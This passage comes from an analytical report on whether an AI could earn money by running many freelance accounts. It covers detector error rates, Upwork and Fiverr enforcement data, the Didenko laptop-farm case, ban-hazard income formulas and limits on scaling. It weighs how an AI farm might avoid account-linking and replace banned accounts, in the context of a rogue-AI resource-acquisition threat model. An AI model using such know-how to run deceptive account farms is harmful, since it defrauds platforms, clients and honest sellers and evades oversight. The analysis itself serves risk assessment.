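The group may also be mixed, with 60 farm accounts and 440 honest ones, for example. A ban based on style would then punish more than seven honest sellers for every farm account. Style would be more useful for deciding which accounts to examine. Five hundred accounts make only 124,750 pairs, compared with half a trillion for the whole platform. If device fingerprints had 18 bits and were evenly spread, the platform would expect about one chance match for every two groups of this size. Several matches within one group would therefore be meaningful, unless the sellers all used an agent that runs on its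 maker's servers.

Behavior is hardest to interpret when a thousand people connect their own accounts to one AI freelancing service. Their proposals would follow the same instructions, share a style and change whenever the instructions did, just as an account farm's would. But click records like Freelancer.com's could show whether an owner spends three minutes reading and correcting a draft or approves forty drafts within a minute.

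## Honest sellers banned and account farms missed

A platform that looks for linked accounts can flag or ban an honest seller, which is a *false positive*, or miss an account that belongs to a farm. Its *detection rate* is the share of farm accounts it finds. Upwork's enforcement report for 2025 and Fiverr's for 2024 give neither error rate for duplicate accounts, so the evidence has to come from appeals, which reveal some of the honest sellers the platforms ban, and from criminal cases, which reveal some of the farms they miss.

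### When half the flags are wrong

Farm accounts are probably a small minority on any large platform, so even a good detector is unreliable. If a marketplace has a million accounts and farms run 1 percent of them, a detector that catches 90 percent of the farm accounts and flags only 1 percent of the honest ones will flag 9,000 farm accounts and 9,900 honest ones.

| | Farm accounts | Honest accounts | Total |
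|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 18,900 flags, or 48 percent, are correct. The detector is unlikely to flag any particular honest seller, but honest accounts outnumber farm accounts 99 to 1.

If *p* is the share of accounts that belong to farms, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the share of honest accounts that the detector flags, then

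share of flags that are right = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on *p*. If farms held 10 percent of the accounts, 91 percent of the flags would be correct, but if they held 0.1 percent, only 8 percent would be. So after a platform drives most farms away, the same detector may flag mostly honest people.

To make 95 percent of the flags in the example right at the same detection rate, the detector could flag only about one honest account in 2,100. A stricter detector usually misses more farm accounts, though. The platform can instead have people review the flagged accounts. If reviewers clear 90 percent of the flagged honest accounts and mistakenly clear 10 percent of the flagged farm accounts, the platform bans 8,100 farm accounts and 990 honest ones. That makes 89 percent of the bans right but lowers the detection rate from 90 to 81 percent.

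### What Upwork and Fiverr report

The EU's Digital Services Act, in full effect since February 2024, requires online platforms to publish figures on how they enforce their rules. In its report for 2025, Upwork (2026) requires automated systems that permanently block accounts to sustain at least 95 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for milder steps such as warnings.

This standard appears in a passage about screening job posts, which clients write, so it may not apply to the systems that look for sellers' duplicate accounts. Upwork doesn't define accuracy. It could mean that 95 percent of blocks are right, in which case one blocked user in 20 is innocent. The standard is much weaker if accuracy means the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions not to block. The detector in the example classifies 98.9 percent of accounts correctly even though most of its flags are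 wrong, and a detector that never flagged anyone would score 99 percent.

Upwork can temporarily restrict a flagged user's account instead of closing it. The freelancer then generally cannot send proposals or receive money until they take a step such as verifying their identity. An honest seller may lose only some time, but the real owner of a rented account can pass the same check.

Upwork received 110,487 appeals against suspensions in 2025 and granted 32,980 of them, or 30 percent. These figures cover all kinds of suspension, and Upwork doesn't separately report those for duplicate accounts. Its staff review every appeal, and the median review time is eight hours. They reverse a decision if the first review was wrong, if the user clarifies something that changes the outcome, or if the policy has since changed. Some of the 32,980 suspensions may therefore have been reasonable when Upwork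 imposed them.

The success rate of appeals may differ from the share of suspensions that are wrong, because honest and dishonest users may not appeal equally often. Two platforms could each grant 30 percent of appeals but have very different shares of wrongful suspensions.

| | Careful platform | Careless platform |
|---|---|---|
| Farm accounts banned | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Honest accounts banned | 474 | 9,900 |
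| Appeals from farm accounts, all refused | 1,100 | 2,300 |
| Appeals from honest accounts, all granted | 474 | 990 |
| Share of appeals granted | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| Share of bans that were wrong | 5 percent | 52 percent |

Upwork's figures fit both the careful platform, where every honest seller appeals, and the careless one, where nine in ten give up. They do show that Upwork makes many mistakes, since tens of thousands of users got a suspension reversed in a single year.

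Fiverr's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report 2024* covers the EU from February 17 to December 31, 2024. Fiverr blocked 845,361 users for "account violations", the closest figure in either company's report to a count of mass suspensions. Fiverr does not define the category, which could include fake profiles and stolen accounts as well as duplicates. About four in five actions in this category were manual.

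Another 1,235 sellers lost only the right to sell because of account violations. This is one of Fiverr's penalties for operating multiple accounts, but Fiverr could also have blocked people for doing so, so this number is not a count of sellers with multiple accounts either.

Blocked users filed 6,825 appeals, and Fiverr reversed 1,150 of the decisions, or 17 percent. It reversed 20 percent of the 13,277 decisions that restricted users appealed. Fewer than one blocked user in 100 appealed, perhaps because many had opened throwaway accounts and could open another. The number of appeals from restricted users is hard to reconcile with the report's enforcement tables, which list fewer than 4,000 such users.

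Neither report gives an exact count of active accounts, so these totals can't be used to calculate a ban hazard, the chance that an active account gets banned in a given month.

### The Didenko case

The best-documented example of accounts that platforms missed is Upworksell, a public website where customers could buy or rent freelance accounts in other people's names. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian from Kyiv, ran the site. FBI special agent David Booth described the business to a US court in April 2024 in *Affidavit in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant*. Financial records connected with the business went back to January 2018.

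Didenko offered accounts on three freelance platforms and three money transfer services. He also arranged for people in the United States to host computers for his customers. A house or office used this way is called a *laptop farm*. An employer sends a laptop to the address, and the worker controls it from another country. Booth counted at least three such farms in the United States, with about 79 computers.

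When the FBI searched Didenko's email, it found a spreadsheet of about 871 proxy identities. Many of the stored photographs showed people holding their own identity documents, which suggests they had agreed to lend their names, but the owners of six US passports in the files had reported them lost or stolen. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty in DC in Laptop Farm Scheme* describes the identities as "stolen or borrowed".

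The Record's *Ukrainian national gets 5-year sentence* describes all 871 as Americans, but the spreadsheet in Booth's account also included Ukrainians. The Record reports that at least 18 people had their identities stolen, and 13 of them were left with false tax debts. CyberScoop's *Ukrainian sentenced to 5 years in prison* reports that Didenko created more than 2,500 accounts. These included money transfer, email and social media accounts, so the number of freelance accounts was smaller.

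In 2023, one customer agreed to rent a freelance account for $80 a month and a hosted computer for $200 a month. Some of the people who lent their names would also appear in video interviews for the customer. Many customers were programmers working for North Korea, which sends them abroad to earn money despite UN sanctions. Didenko told the court that he did not know this until 2024, but in March 2023 he wrote to a customer that he had heard some of his clients were North Korean.

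According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*, in 2021 the workers began using the identities to get hired on freelance platforms. They fraudulently got jobs at 40 US companies. The department seized the website on May 16, 2024, and Polish police arrested Didenko. He pleaded guilty in November 2025. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, and he agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million.

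Didenko's files contained conversations about account suspensions, so at least one company was closing accounts. But the suspensions did not stop the business, which had been advertising openly online.

Employers also caught individual impostors. One company hired a man after three video interviews and a background check by another firm, and dismissed him only after the real owner of the identity got in touch. A second company recognized false documents in the same name. The victim had already received a laptop from a business he had never worked for.

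Within ten weeks in early 2024, six companies submitted that man's identity to the US government's system for checking work eligibility. Each company dealt with one applicant, so the repetition was easy to see only in the central records.

### How much the identities earned

The Justice Department says only that Didenko's clients earned "hundreds of thousands of dollars". If that means between $200,000 and $900,000, the average is about $230 to $1,030 for each of the 871 identities, or $6 to $26 a month over the roughly 40 months from the start of 2021 to the seizure.

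This is a very rough average. The 871 is a maximum, and some identities may never have found work. Others served several employers at once. The income figure is vague and may include only wages that investigators could trace. It also leaves out what the workers spent to rent accounts and computers.

Other evidence suggests that the identities in active use earned much more. A customer would not keep paying $80 a month for an account that brought in $26. One of Didenko's customers expected about $12,000 on a single payday from two companies. The low average probably combines a few well-paid identities with many that earned little or nothing.

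Estimates of what North Korean workers earn are far higher. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 governments that tracks violations of sanctions on North Korea, estimates that a typical worker earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month, with some earning substantially more. *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report*, from 38 North, a website that specializes in the country, reports these figures.

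MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) gives a different account in its chapter on these workers, with $10,000 as both the average for workers posted abroad and the minimum quota. If the average equals the minimum, either many workers miss their quota or the numbers are approximate. The $3,500 figure in that chapter is the lowest target one manager set for his team, and his highest was $100,000. The Justice Department has reported that individual workers earned up to $300,000 a year, or $25,000 a month.

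MSMT also estimates that Didenko supported at least 300 North Korean workers. At $3,500 each, they would have earned $1.05 million in one month, more than the Justice Department's figure for the whole scheme. Idle identities alone can't explain a gap that large. Either most of the 300 earned far less than the usual estimate, or the department counted only a small part of their income.

The national totals are uncertain too. MSMT's headcounts for early 2025 add up to about 1,450 to 3,200 workers, including those inside North Korea. At $10,000 a month each, they would earn $174 million to $384 million a year. MSMT's estimate of 2024 earnings is $350 million to $800 million, so the two ranges barely overlap. MSMT calls its headcounts conservative, and a higher count would reduce the difference.

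Better records exist for one team in Laos, which earned more than $2.5 million between mid-2019 and mid-2024, or about $42,000 a month. MSMT names six of its workers, apart from the probable leader. If six people worked there throughout, each brought in about $7,000 a month on average.

These figures are incomes per worker, but the multiplication argument depends on income per account. In late 2024, one North Korean worker was dividing their labor among at least 12 false identities. If that person earned $10,000 a month, the average would be at most about $830 per identity.

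Earnings also depend on the kind of work. A worker using a Ukrainian identity probably earned more than €200,000 in about a year as a freelance developer for a single European manufacturer. Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, helped workers get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million in three years. According to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme*, the workers used more than 60 Americans' identities. That comes to around $280,000 per identity, or nearly $8,000 a month, hundreds of times the average in the Didenko case.

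Chapman's workers often held salaried jobs at large companies, so their income is poor evidence of what an account could earn by designing logos or making small website repairs. That income is also gross revenue, and most of it goes to other people. MSMT reports that a worker may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent after paying the North Korean government, superiors and outside helpers.

### Who found the farms

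The public cases came to light in several ways, and freelance platforms have a small part in most of the published accounts.

| What came to light | Who found it |
|---|---|
| Didenko's 871 proxy identities | The FBI, by searching his accounts |
| More than 90 computers in Chapman's home | The FBI, by searching the house |
| Nine suspect contractors at a US security company | The company itself, after an outside tip |
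| One worker with at least 12 identities | Mandiant, a security company |
| More than 20 payment accounts managed from Argentina | A government in MSMT; the payment company closed them |
| 845,361 blocked users in the EU, for various account violations | Fiverr |

In September 2023, the security company learned that someone had updated the professional profile of one of the nine contractors from a network address associated with a North Korean espionage group. That contractor had left six months before this discovery. The company then looked for similar methods among its other workers and found the other eight, who had also left. All nine had come through outside staffing agencies.

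A dissatisfied customer connected the Didenko and Chapman cases. In September 2023, Didenko's laptop farm in Virginia was slow to set up a computer, so the customer had the computer sent to Chapman instead. The FBI searched Chapman's home the next month in a separate investigation. Notes on the computers matched each one to an employer and an identity.

MSMT describes a group of North Korean developers who freelanced for one US software company for eight years, until November 2024. In another case, a company dismissed a worker soon after hiring him because he missed deadlines, not because it had discovered who he was.

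Since 2024, US authorities have treated the helpers inside the country as a weak point. The Justice Department has announced a series of actions against them, including in January and June 2025. In the January case, prosecutors charged two North Koreans and three people accused of helping them. Closing one supplier can hurt many workers at once. After Didenko's arrest, some of his customers lost jobs at two or more US companies because they could no longer reach their laptops.

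But MSMT reports that the trade in Ukrainian identities continued to grow in 2025, and that organized groups had replaced many of the individual sellers. Payment companies also closed accounts and delayed wages, which pushed some workers toward cryptocurrency.

Upwork is listed among the companies that contributed information to MSMT's report, so a platform may play a larger part in an investigation than the court documents show.

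### Why caught farms are a poor sample

The known cases do not show how often platforms catch farms, because the public mostly hears about farms that grew large before they failed. A farm that a platform closes in its first week is unlikely to end up in court, and undetected farms leave no record.

Suppose police have exposed ten farms, and another 990 small farms existed. If platforms quickly closed 900 of those and nobody found the other 90, platforms caught 90 percent of all the farms. If platforms closed only 90 and nobody found the other 900, they caught 9 percent. The ten court cases would look the same either way.

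North Korea's involvement in these schemes distorts the sample further. The FBI has a national security reason to investigate, and other governments share information about sanctions. Someone who runs 20 duplicate accounts to sell more logos would attract much less interest. Most of the published evidence also concerns programmers, who earn more than many other freelancers.

Employers have reasons to keep quiet about having hired North Korean IT workers. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists damage to reputation, lost customers and legal liability. It treats as an exception one security company that published an account of its experience in 2024, including how it had interviewed the worker and checked his identity.

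Platforms' own measures of success have a similar problem. Upwork reports that proposals from "bad-actor" freelancers fell by 82 percent in 2025, but does not publish how many there were in either year. The number could have fallen from a million to 180,000, or from 10,000 to 1,800. The category presumably includes scammers as well as any account farms.

Even with a baseline, the figure would be hard to interpret. Upwork can count only the proposals it recognizes as coming from bad actors. That count would fall if there were fewer bad actors or if Upwork banned them sooner, but also if they got better at looking honest. In a made-up example, bad actors send 100,000 proposals in both years. If Upwork recognizes half of them in the first year and 9 percent in the second, the count falls by 82 percent while the problem stays the same size. Upwork's investments in fraud detection make this extreme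 case unlikely, but the percentage alone does not rule it out.

Seized records could provide better evidence because they don't rely on the platforms' own judgment of which accounts were bad. Didenko's spreadsheet listed accounts that investigators knew to be false. The platforms could check it against their own records to see how many they had already banned, and when. If, for example, they had banned 300 of 600 freelance accounts before the FBI became involved, their detection rate for this group would be 50 percent. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and it would cover only one supplier's accounts.

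### How an AI farm would differ

Didenko supplied the accounts, but hundreds of other people used them, whereas an account farm has a single operator. His customers had different skills and habits, which would probably make their accounts harder to link by behavior than those of an AI farm.

An AI farm's income would also be more concentrated. Didenko collected rent and fees, while his customers earned the wages. If one AI ran all the accounts itself, it would have no programmers or managers to pay and could keep what was left after expenses.

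However, an AI farm would have trouble getting the best-paid jobs in these cases. Many of the jobs involved video interviews, company laptops and long relationships with employers. One impostor claimed to be on disability leave when a government contract required fingerprints. CSIS reports that North Korean workers already use AI to write applications and to alter their faces and voices in interviews, but a person can still step in when something goes wrong. An AI working alone might have to settle for small fixed-price jobs, which often require less personal contact and pay much less than $10,000 a month.

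Identities would also limit how fast the farm could grow. Didenko's records span a little more than six years and average about 12 new identities a month. At that pace, collecting a thousand would take seven years, even if the operator could start a thousand copies of the AI in an afternoon. A richer operator could presumably buy identities faster, particularly now that more groups sell them, but each one would still come from a real person or a forged document that might fail a check.

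An AI farm might leave fewer human witnesses. Much of the evidence against Didenko came from his messages to customers, and copies of an AI would not need to message each other about problems such as a late laptop. Didenko also employed a technical manager and a finance manager, and in March 2024 someone using his contact details wrote to a tip line about North Koreans buying accounts.

They would still need to keep track of names, passwords and jobs, and investigators who found those records could identify every account. If the AI used a model hosted by another company, that company might also be able to see the same customer working under hundreds of names. None of the human farms had a supplier that could see so much of their work.

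## How long an account lasts and whether it repays its cost

A new freelance account costs money before it earns any. Premise 4, that accounts last long enough to repay their cost, therefore depends on how long the ramp-up takes, what the account earns afterwards and how soon the platform bans it.

### Why a new account earns little at first

Online gig platforms have many more workers than jobs at any one time (Stanton and Thomas, 2025, *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*), so clients usually have plenty of sellers to choose from. A seller without reviews has to compete with established ones and pay for every bid, including losing ones. Clients are also wary of newcomers, as the theory of cheap pseudonyms predicts.

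Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025) measured this disadvantage in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*. They set up four profiles on one of the largest freelance platforms, two with no past jobs and two with equally good records. Between May and August 2025, they used all four to apply for 703 jobs in data entry and virtual assistance. Within each pair, one profile bid the client's full budget and the other bid 20 percent less.

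| Applicant | Client opened the application | Client replied |
|---|---|---|
| Established, full budget | 9.5 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Established, 20 percent less | 10.5 percent | 6.1 percent |
| New, full budget | 4.6 percent | 3.4 percent |
| New, 20 percent less | 9.4 percent | 5.3 percent |

With the discount, a newcomer got as many replies as an established seller who bid the full budget. Even then, about 19 of every 20 applications got no reply. The average data entry job drew 64 applications.

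Ahmed and colleagues also estimated what a newcomer would earn in the first year by sending ten applications a month, the usual pace among the freelancers they surveyed. After application fees, the newcomer would make $297 by always bidding the full budget and $596 by bidding 20 percent less. A newcomer who bid the full budget would need 88 applications, or almost nine months, to earn the first $100. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because they assume that every reply leads to a job.

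An AI could get through its ramp-up faster, since it could send 88 applications in a week if there were enough suitable jobs. Its copies could also share what they learn. Many newcomers wrongly believe that clients take a low bid as a sign of poor work. In a simulation by Ahmed and colleagues, a typical worker needed about 200 applications and $290 in fees to discover the mistake. An operator would have to go through that only once, and every copy could then use the lesson. But clients still take time to choose a seller, check the work and write a review, and each account needs its own reviews.

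The best evidence for the value of a first review comes from *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014), a field experiment on oDesk, which later became part of Upwork. Pallais invited data entry workers to apply for a ten-hour job and hired 952 at random from the 3,767 applicants who asked for $3 an hour or less. The other 2,815 were the control group. On average, the applicants who had never had a job on oDesk had been on the site for just over four months and had sent about 23 applications.

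Over the next two months, 12 percent of the inexperienced workers in the control group found a job, and the group earned an average of $10 each. Of the inexperienced workers whom Pallais hired and gave an ordinary short review, 30 percent found another job, and the group averaged $27. Of the experienced workers in the control group, 55 percent found a job, and the group averaged $121.

The timing suggests that the review made the difference. While the workers were doing Pallais's job, other clients could see that someone had hired them but could not yet see a rating. During that week, the workers were no more likely than the control group to get other work. Their prospects improved as soon as the ratings appeared.

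In a 2010 experiment, a first review nearly tripled newcomers' earnings, but 70 percent of the workers who received one found no other job within two months. These workers did some of the lowest-paid work on the site, so an AI that programs well might do better. But it would have to win its first job from an ordinary client, while the workers in the experiment were given theirs at random by a researcher.

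Most accounts never obtain work. *How many online workers are there in the world* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) estimated that online labor platforms had 163 million registered worker profiles. About 14 million (8.6 percent) had ever obtained work, and only 3.3 million (2 percent) had completed at least ten projects or earned at least $1,000.

These percentages are uncertain because Kässi and colleagues could find the share of profiles with any work for only seven platforms, where it ranged from 0.2 to 36.8 percent. The 2 percent figure comes from six platforms. Many people open a profile and never use it, so 8.6 percent is not the chance that a determined seller will find work. Still, an operator with a thousand profiles would have far fewer than a thousand incomes.

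### Fewer small jobs to start with

Sellers who started in 2026 had fewer easy first jobs to bid on. Upwork (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that "lower-complexity work continues to shift toward automation". Its active clients fell from 796,000 to 763,000 in a year. Earlier in 2026, chief executive Hayden Brown told investors that AI adoption was reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to Barchart's *Upwork Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*.

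Larger jobs held up better. In the third quarter, Upwork reported record spending per contract, up 9 percent from a year before. The number of contracts worth $100,000 or more grew by 7 percent. Clients with jobs this large are unlikely to choose a seller with no reviews.

Upwork's figures don't separate entry-level jobs, but Vollna, a company that tracks job posts on the site, has counted them. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that clients marked nearly 15 percent of posts as entry-level in 2024 and less than 9 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the number of entry-level posts fell by 29.3 percent, from 106,485 to 75,268, while posts overall fell by 19.1 percent. Moving into AI work doesn't solve the problem, because only about 4 percent of posts in the IT category that includes AI technology were entry-level, and clients wanted an expert for nearly half.

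Some of the missing posts may never have been real jobs. Upwork blocked about 554,000 potential scam jobs before they appeared in 2025, and better screening could have removed many posts that claimed to need no experience. But Brown's remark about small contracts concerns real client activity, so screening is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

The older evidence about ramp-up is now harder to rely on, because an AI that is good at small, simple jobs looks for its first reviews in the part of the market that AI is shrinking fastest.

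### What an account is worth before its ban

The costs and risks fit into one formula. If *h* is the ban hazard, or monthly chance of a ban, then over the account's whole life,

expected net income = (1 − *h*)^*r* × *m*/*h* − *k*/*h* − *c*.

The other letters stand for the following:

- *r* is the ramp-up in months.
- *m* is the monthly margin after the ramp-up, meaning what is left of the income from jobs after the platform's fee and the cost of doing the work.
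- *k* is the monthly running cost, which the operator pays even if the account has no work. It includes bids and the computing needed to find jobs.
- *c* is the one-time setup cost.

If the hazard is the same every month, an account lasts 1/*h* months on average, counting the month of the ban. The operator pays the running cost *k* in each of those months, for an expected total of *k*/*h*. The account earns nothing during the ramp-up, which it survives with probability (1 − *h*)^*r*. An account that survives can expect to last another 1/*h* months, because under a constant hazard an old account is as likely to be banned as a new one. The first term is the margin multiplied by those months and by the chance of reaching them.

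Suppose, for illustration, that an account costs $150 to set up and $40 a month to run, and earns a margin of $500 a month after a three-month ramp-up. At a monthly hazard of 5 percent, the account lasts 20 months on average and nets about $7,620 over its life. At 20 percent, it lasts five months on average and nets $930. At 50 percent, it loses $105 on average, because only one account in eight survives the ramp-up. The account breaks even at a hazard of about 41 percent.

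The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | *h* = 5% | *h* = 20% | *h* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $7,624 | $930 | −$105 |
| The platform keeps $500 at the ban | $7,195 | $674 | −$168 |
| Ramp-up takes six months | $6,401 | $305 | −$214 |
| Only 30 percent of surviving accounts ever find regular work | $1,622 | $34 | −$193 |
| Running cost is $280 a month | $2,824 | −$270 | −$585 |
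| Monthly margin is $100 | $765 | −$94 | −$205 |

A ban can also cost the operator money that the account has already earned. On Upwork, a seller may wait up to 19 days after submitting work for the money to become available, so a busy account nearly always has some payment pending. When Upwork blocks an account permanently, the owner can often still log in and see past records but can't do anything in the marketplace. If Upwork suspects malicious intent, it may lock the owner out entirely. Upwork doesn't explain in its transparency report what happens to the balance.

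If the operator loses $500 each time the platform bans an account that has started earning, expected income falls by (1 − *h*)^*r* × $500. That is about 6 percent of income at a 5 percent hazard and more than a quarter at 20 percent. The loss is larger for a seller with big projects, who may have several thousand dollars awaiting a client's approval.

The formula optimistically assumes that every account that survives the ramp-up then finds regular work. The 30 percent in the table is the share of Pallais's reviewed newcomers who found another job, and one more job is much less than regular work. The operator could limit its losses by closing accounts that fail to sell, but only after giving them enough time to find work.

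A rented account costs more to run. The $280 in the table is the monthly price one of Didenko's customers agreed to pay for an account and a hosted computer. At that price, an account in the example loses money at a hazard of 20 percent, though it would be profitable if the operator owned it.

### When one discovery ends many accounts

So far, each account faces its ban alone. If a platform has linked several accounts and bans them together, each also faces the risk that the platform will discover one of the others. If every account has a chance *q* of discovery each month, and one discovery ends a cluster of *n* accounts, then the hazard for the whole cluster is

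*h* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each account has a 2 percent chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is discovered is 18 percent for 10 linked accounts and 64 percent for 50. The table shows the original example worked out for each case.

| | One account alone | 10 linked accounts | 50 linked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly ban hazard | 2 percent | 18 percent | 64 percent |
| Average life | 50 months | 5.5 months | 1.6 months |
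| Expected net income per account | $21,380 | $1,120 | −$175 |
| Expected net income in total | $21,380 | $11,200 | −$8,750 |

The ten linked accounts together earn about half as much over their lives as one account alone. Once established, they earn money roughly ten times as fast, but they last only about a ninth as long, and nearly half the clusters end before they finish ramping up.

This is the harshest case. If the platform bans only the account it discovers, the hazard stays at 2 percent, and real enforcement probably falls somewhere in between. The formula also assumes that discoveries are independent. If the same mistake tends to expose several accounts at once, the cluster has fewer separate chances to fail, and the hazard is lower than the formula gives.

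A large farm would need extremely good concealment to avoid the problem, though. In the earlier example of a 1,000-account farm, careful separation still left about 800 accounts in one cluster. Even if each of them had only a one in 1,000 chance of discovery per month, the cluster would have a 55 percent chance of discovery each month.

### Can an AI simply replace banned accounts?

An AI operator might not need its accounts to last. A person who loses an account loses months of effort and may give up, but an AI operator can start another copy within minutes and pay it no wages while the new account gets established. If accounts are cheap enough, the operator could treat bans as a routine expense.

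The formula can test this. Suppose the operator opens a new account immediately after every ban, so that it always has the same number. Multiplying the lifetime formula by *h* gives the average net income per month for each place in the farm:

(1 − *h*)^*r* × *m* − *k* − *ch*.

In the original example, an account that was never banned would net $460 a month after its ramp-up. If banned accounts are replaced immediately, the average falls to $381 a month at a ban hazard of 5 percent and $186 at 20 percent. At 50 percent, each place loses about $53 a month because the replacements also lose money on average. The objection is therefore right only when bans are rare, since replacement then preserves most of the income.

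Most of the cost of replacing an account is the income lost while the new one ramps up. At a hazard of 20 percent, setting up new accounts costs an average of only $30 a month per place. But about half the farm's accounts are ramping up at any time, which costs $244 a month per place in lost income. Cheaper AI would lower the running cost, but new accounts would still start without reviews. The operator could open spare accounts in advance, but it would still have to pay for their ramp-up, and the platform could ban them too.

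Replacing lost accounts also helps less when they are linked. Ten separate accounts, each with a 2 percent hazard, would together net about $4,280 a month. If one discovery ended all ten and the operator replaced them with another linked ten each time, the total would be about $2,050. Net income from such a cluster peaks at about 11 accounts, and a cluster of 27 or more would lose money.

The supply of identities also limits how many accounts an operator can keep. Under a rule like Upwork's one account for life, a banned identity can't be reused. A farm with 1,000 accounts would need 50 new identities a month at a monthly hazard of 5 percent, and 200 at 20 percent. Didenko's records grew by an average of about 12 identities a month. At that rate, an operator could keep about 240 accounts going at the lower hazard and 60 at the higher one, however many copies of the AI it could run.

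Replacement accounts may also be easier to detect, because a new account that shares a payout account or device with a banned one can look suspicious from its first day. Its hazard would then be higher than the old account's, and the calculation above would overstate the earnings from replacing banned accounts.

### The inputs nobody has measured

The most important missing number is the ban hazard, which nobody can calculate from Upwork's and Fiverr's enforcement reports. The reports are consistent with a hazard of either 5 or 20 percent, and the income in the example differs by a factor of eight between those two rates.

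The hazard probably also changes over an account's life, and the timing of bans affects the operator's profit. Suppose a platform bans half of all new accounts in their first month but only 5 percent of the survivors in each later month. With the other inputs unchanged, each account would bring in an average of about $3,920, because most of the bans come before the operator has spent much. An operator who saw only the early bans might assume a constant hazard of 50 percent and wrongly expect to lose money. If the platform instead tends to ban accounts once they are busy, the operator pays for the ramp-up and loses the account just as it becomes profitable.

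How quickly an AI seller's income would grow, and at what margin, is nearly as uncertain. Pallais studied cheap data entry, as did Ahmed and colleagues, and the recent trials of AI businesses took place outside freelance platforms. No published study has followed openly AI-run accounts on a freelance platform from first bid to regular income. No one outside the platforms knows what share of a cluster of linked accounts they usually ban, or how much money sellers lose when that happens.

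## Why the incomes of many copies do not add up

Suppose that platforms never banned anyone, so a thousand accounts could all keep trading for years. Premise 5, that the incomes add up, could still fail because the accounts all sell in the same market. The *scaling ratio* measures how far the incomes add up:

scaling ratio = net income of *n* accounts ÷ (*n* × net income of one account).

A ratio of 1 means that the accounts' incomes add up fully. If ten accounts have a ratio of 0.6, together they earn six times as much as the first account. Adding accounts therefore remains profitable even as the ratio falls, as long as each new account adds more income than it costs.

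### Copies that bid on the same job

Suppose 20 outside sellers bid on a job, and a farm adds *a* bids of its own. If the client picks at random, the farm wins with probability *a*/(*a* + 20). Winning is worth $200 after the cost of the work, and each bid costs $2, so the farm's expected profit in dollars is

200 × *a*/(*a* + 20) − 2*a*.

| Farm's bids | Chance of winning | Expected profit | Scaling ratio |
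|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | $7.52 | 1 |
| 10 | 33 percent | $46.67 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 56 percent | $61.11 | 0.32 |
| 80 | 80 percent | $0 | 0 |
| 100 | 83 percent | −$33.33 | −0.04 |

The farm's tenth bid on a job wins one time in 30, but in almost a third of those cases one of its other nine bids would have won anyway. For the hundredth bid, that share is 83 percent.

With *N* outside bids, the most profitable number of bids is about √(*N* × margin ÷ cost of a bid) − *N*, which gives 25 bids here. It gives 16 with 64 outside bids, the average number of applications for a data entry job in the 2025 experiment by Ahmed and colleagues. When there are more outside bids, the farm's bids take fewer wins from each other, but the expected profit is also small. A single bid against 64 others has an expected profit of $1.08, and ten bids have a scaling ratio of 0.65, about the same as before.

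Assuming that the client chooses at random probably overstates how much extra bids help. Ten proposals from copies of one model may look so similar that the client treats them as one option. Together they would then win only as often as a single bid, bringing in $9.52 on average for $20 spent on bids.

The obvious solution is to spread the copies over different jobs. The next table shows what 100 copies would earn if each copy makes one bid, every job has 20 outside bids, and the farm divides its bids evenly among the jobs.

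| Suitable jobs | Farm's bids per job | Expected profit | Scaling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | $752 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | $709 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 5 | $600 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 10 | $467 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 100 | −$33 | −0.04 |

The copies wouldn't need to plan much. If each picked one of the 100 jobs at random, the farm would still make about $711, because few jobs would get more than two or three of its bids. But copies of one model, with the same instructions and the same list of jobs, are unlikely to choose at random. They may all prefer the same ten posts, which would cut the farm's profit by more than a third.

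Even a well-organized farm runs out of suitable jobs. Vollna counted about 12,500 entry-level posts a month on Upwork in the first half of 2026. A thousand accounts sending 100 proposals a month each would put eight bids on each post. If each post also had 20 outside bids, the ratio would be 0.68. But the posts cover every field on the site. If the AI could do only a fifth of the jobs, the farm would have 40 bids on each of those, and the ratio would fall to 0.18. The farm could also apply for harder jobs, but new accounts rarely win those, and the total size of the market still limits how many jobs it could get.

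### More sellers, lower prices

So far we have assumed that the price of a job stays the same however many accounts the farm adds. In a small niche, more sellers would probably push the price down.

In an invented example, each account sells eight jobs a month, each job costs $40 to do, and the price per job starts at $200 but falls by $1 with every account the farm adds. One account nets $1,272 a month. With 80 accounts, the price is $120 and the farm nets $51,200 a month. That is about 40 times what one account nets alone, so the ratio of the farm's income to 80 times a single account's income is about 0.5. An eighty-first account would earn $632 a month but cost the other 80 accounts $8 each, or $640 in total.

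A single operator would therefore stop at 80. If each copy worked for itself, as rogue AIs in some scenarios do, the 81st would join because it would consider only its own $632. More would follow until there were about 160 accounts and nobody earned anything. The result depends on the $1, which is a guess. Prices would fall less if human sellers left the niche as it became less profitable.

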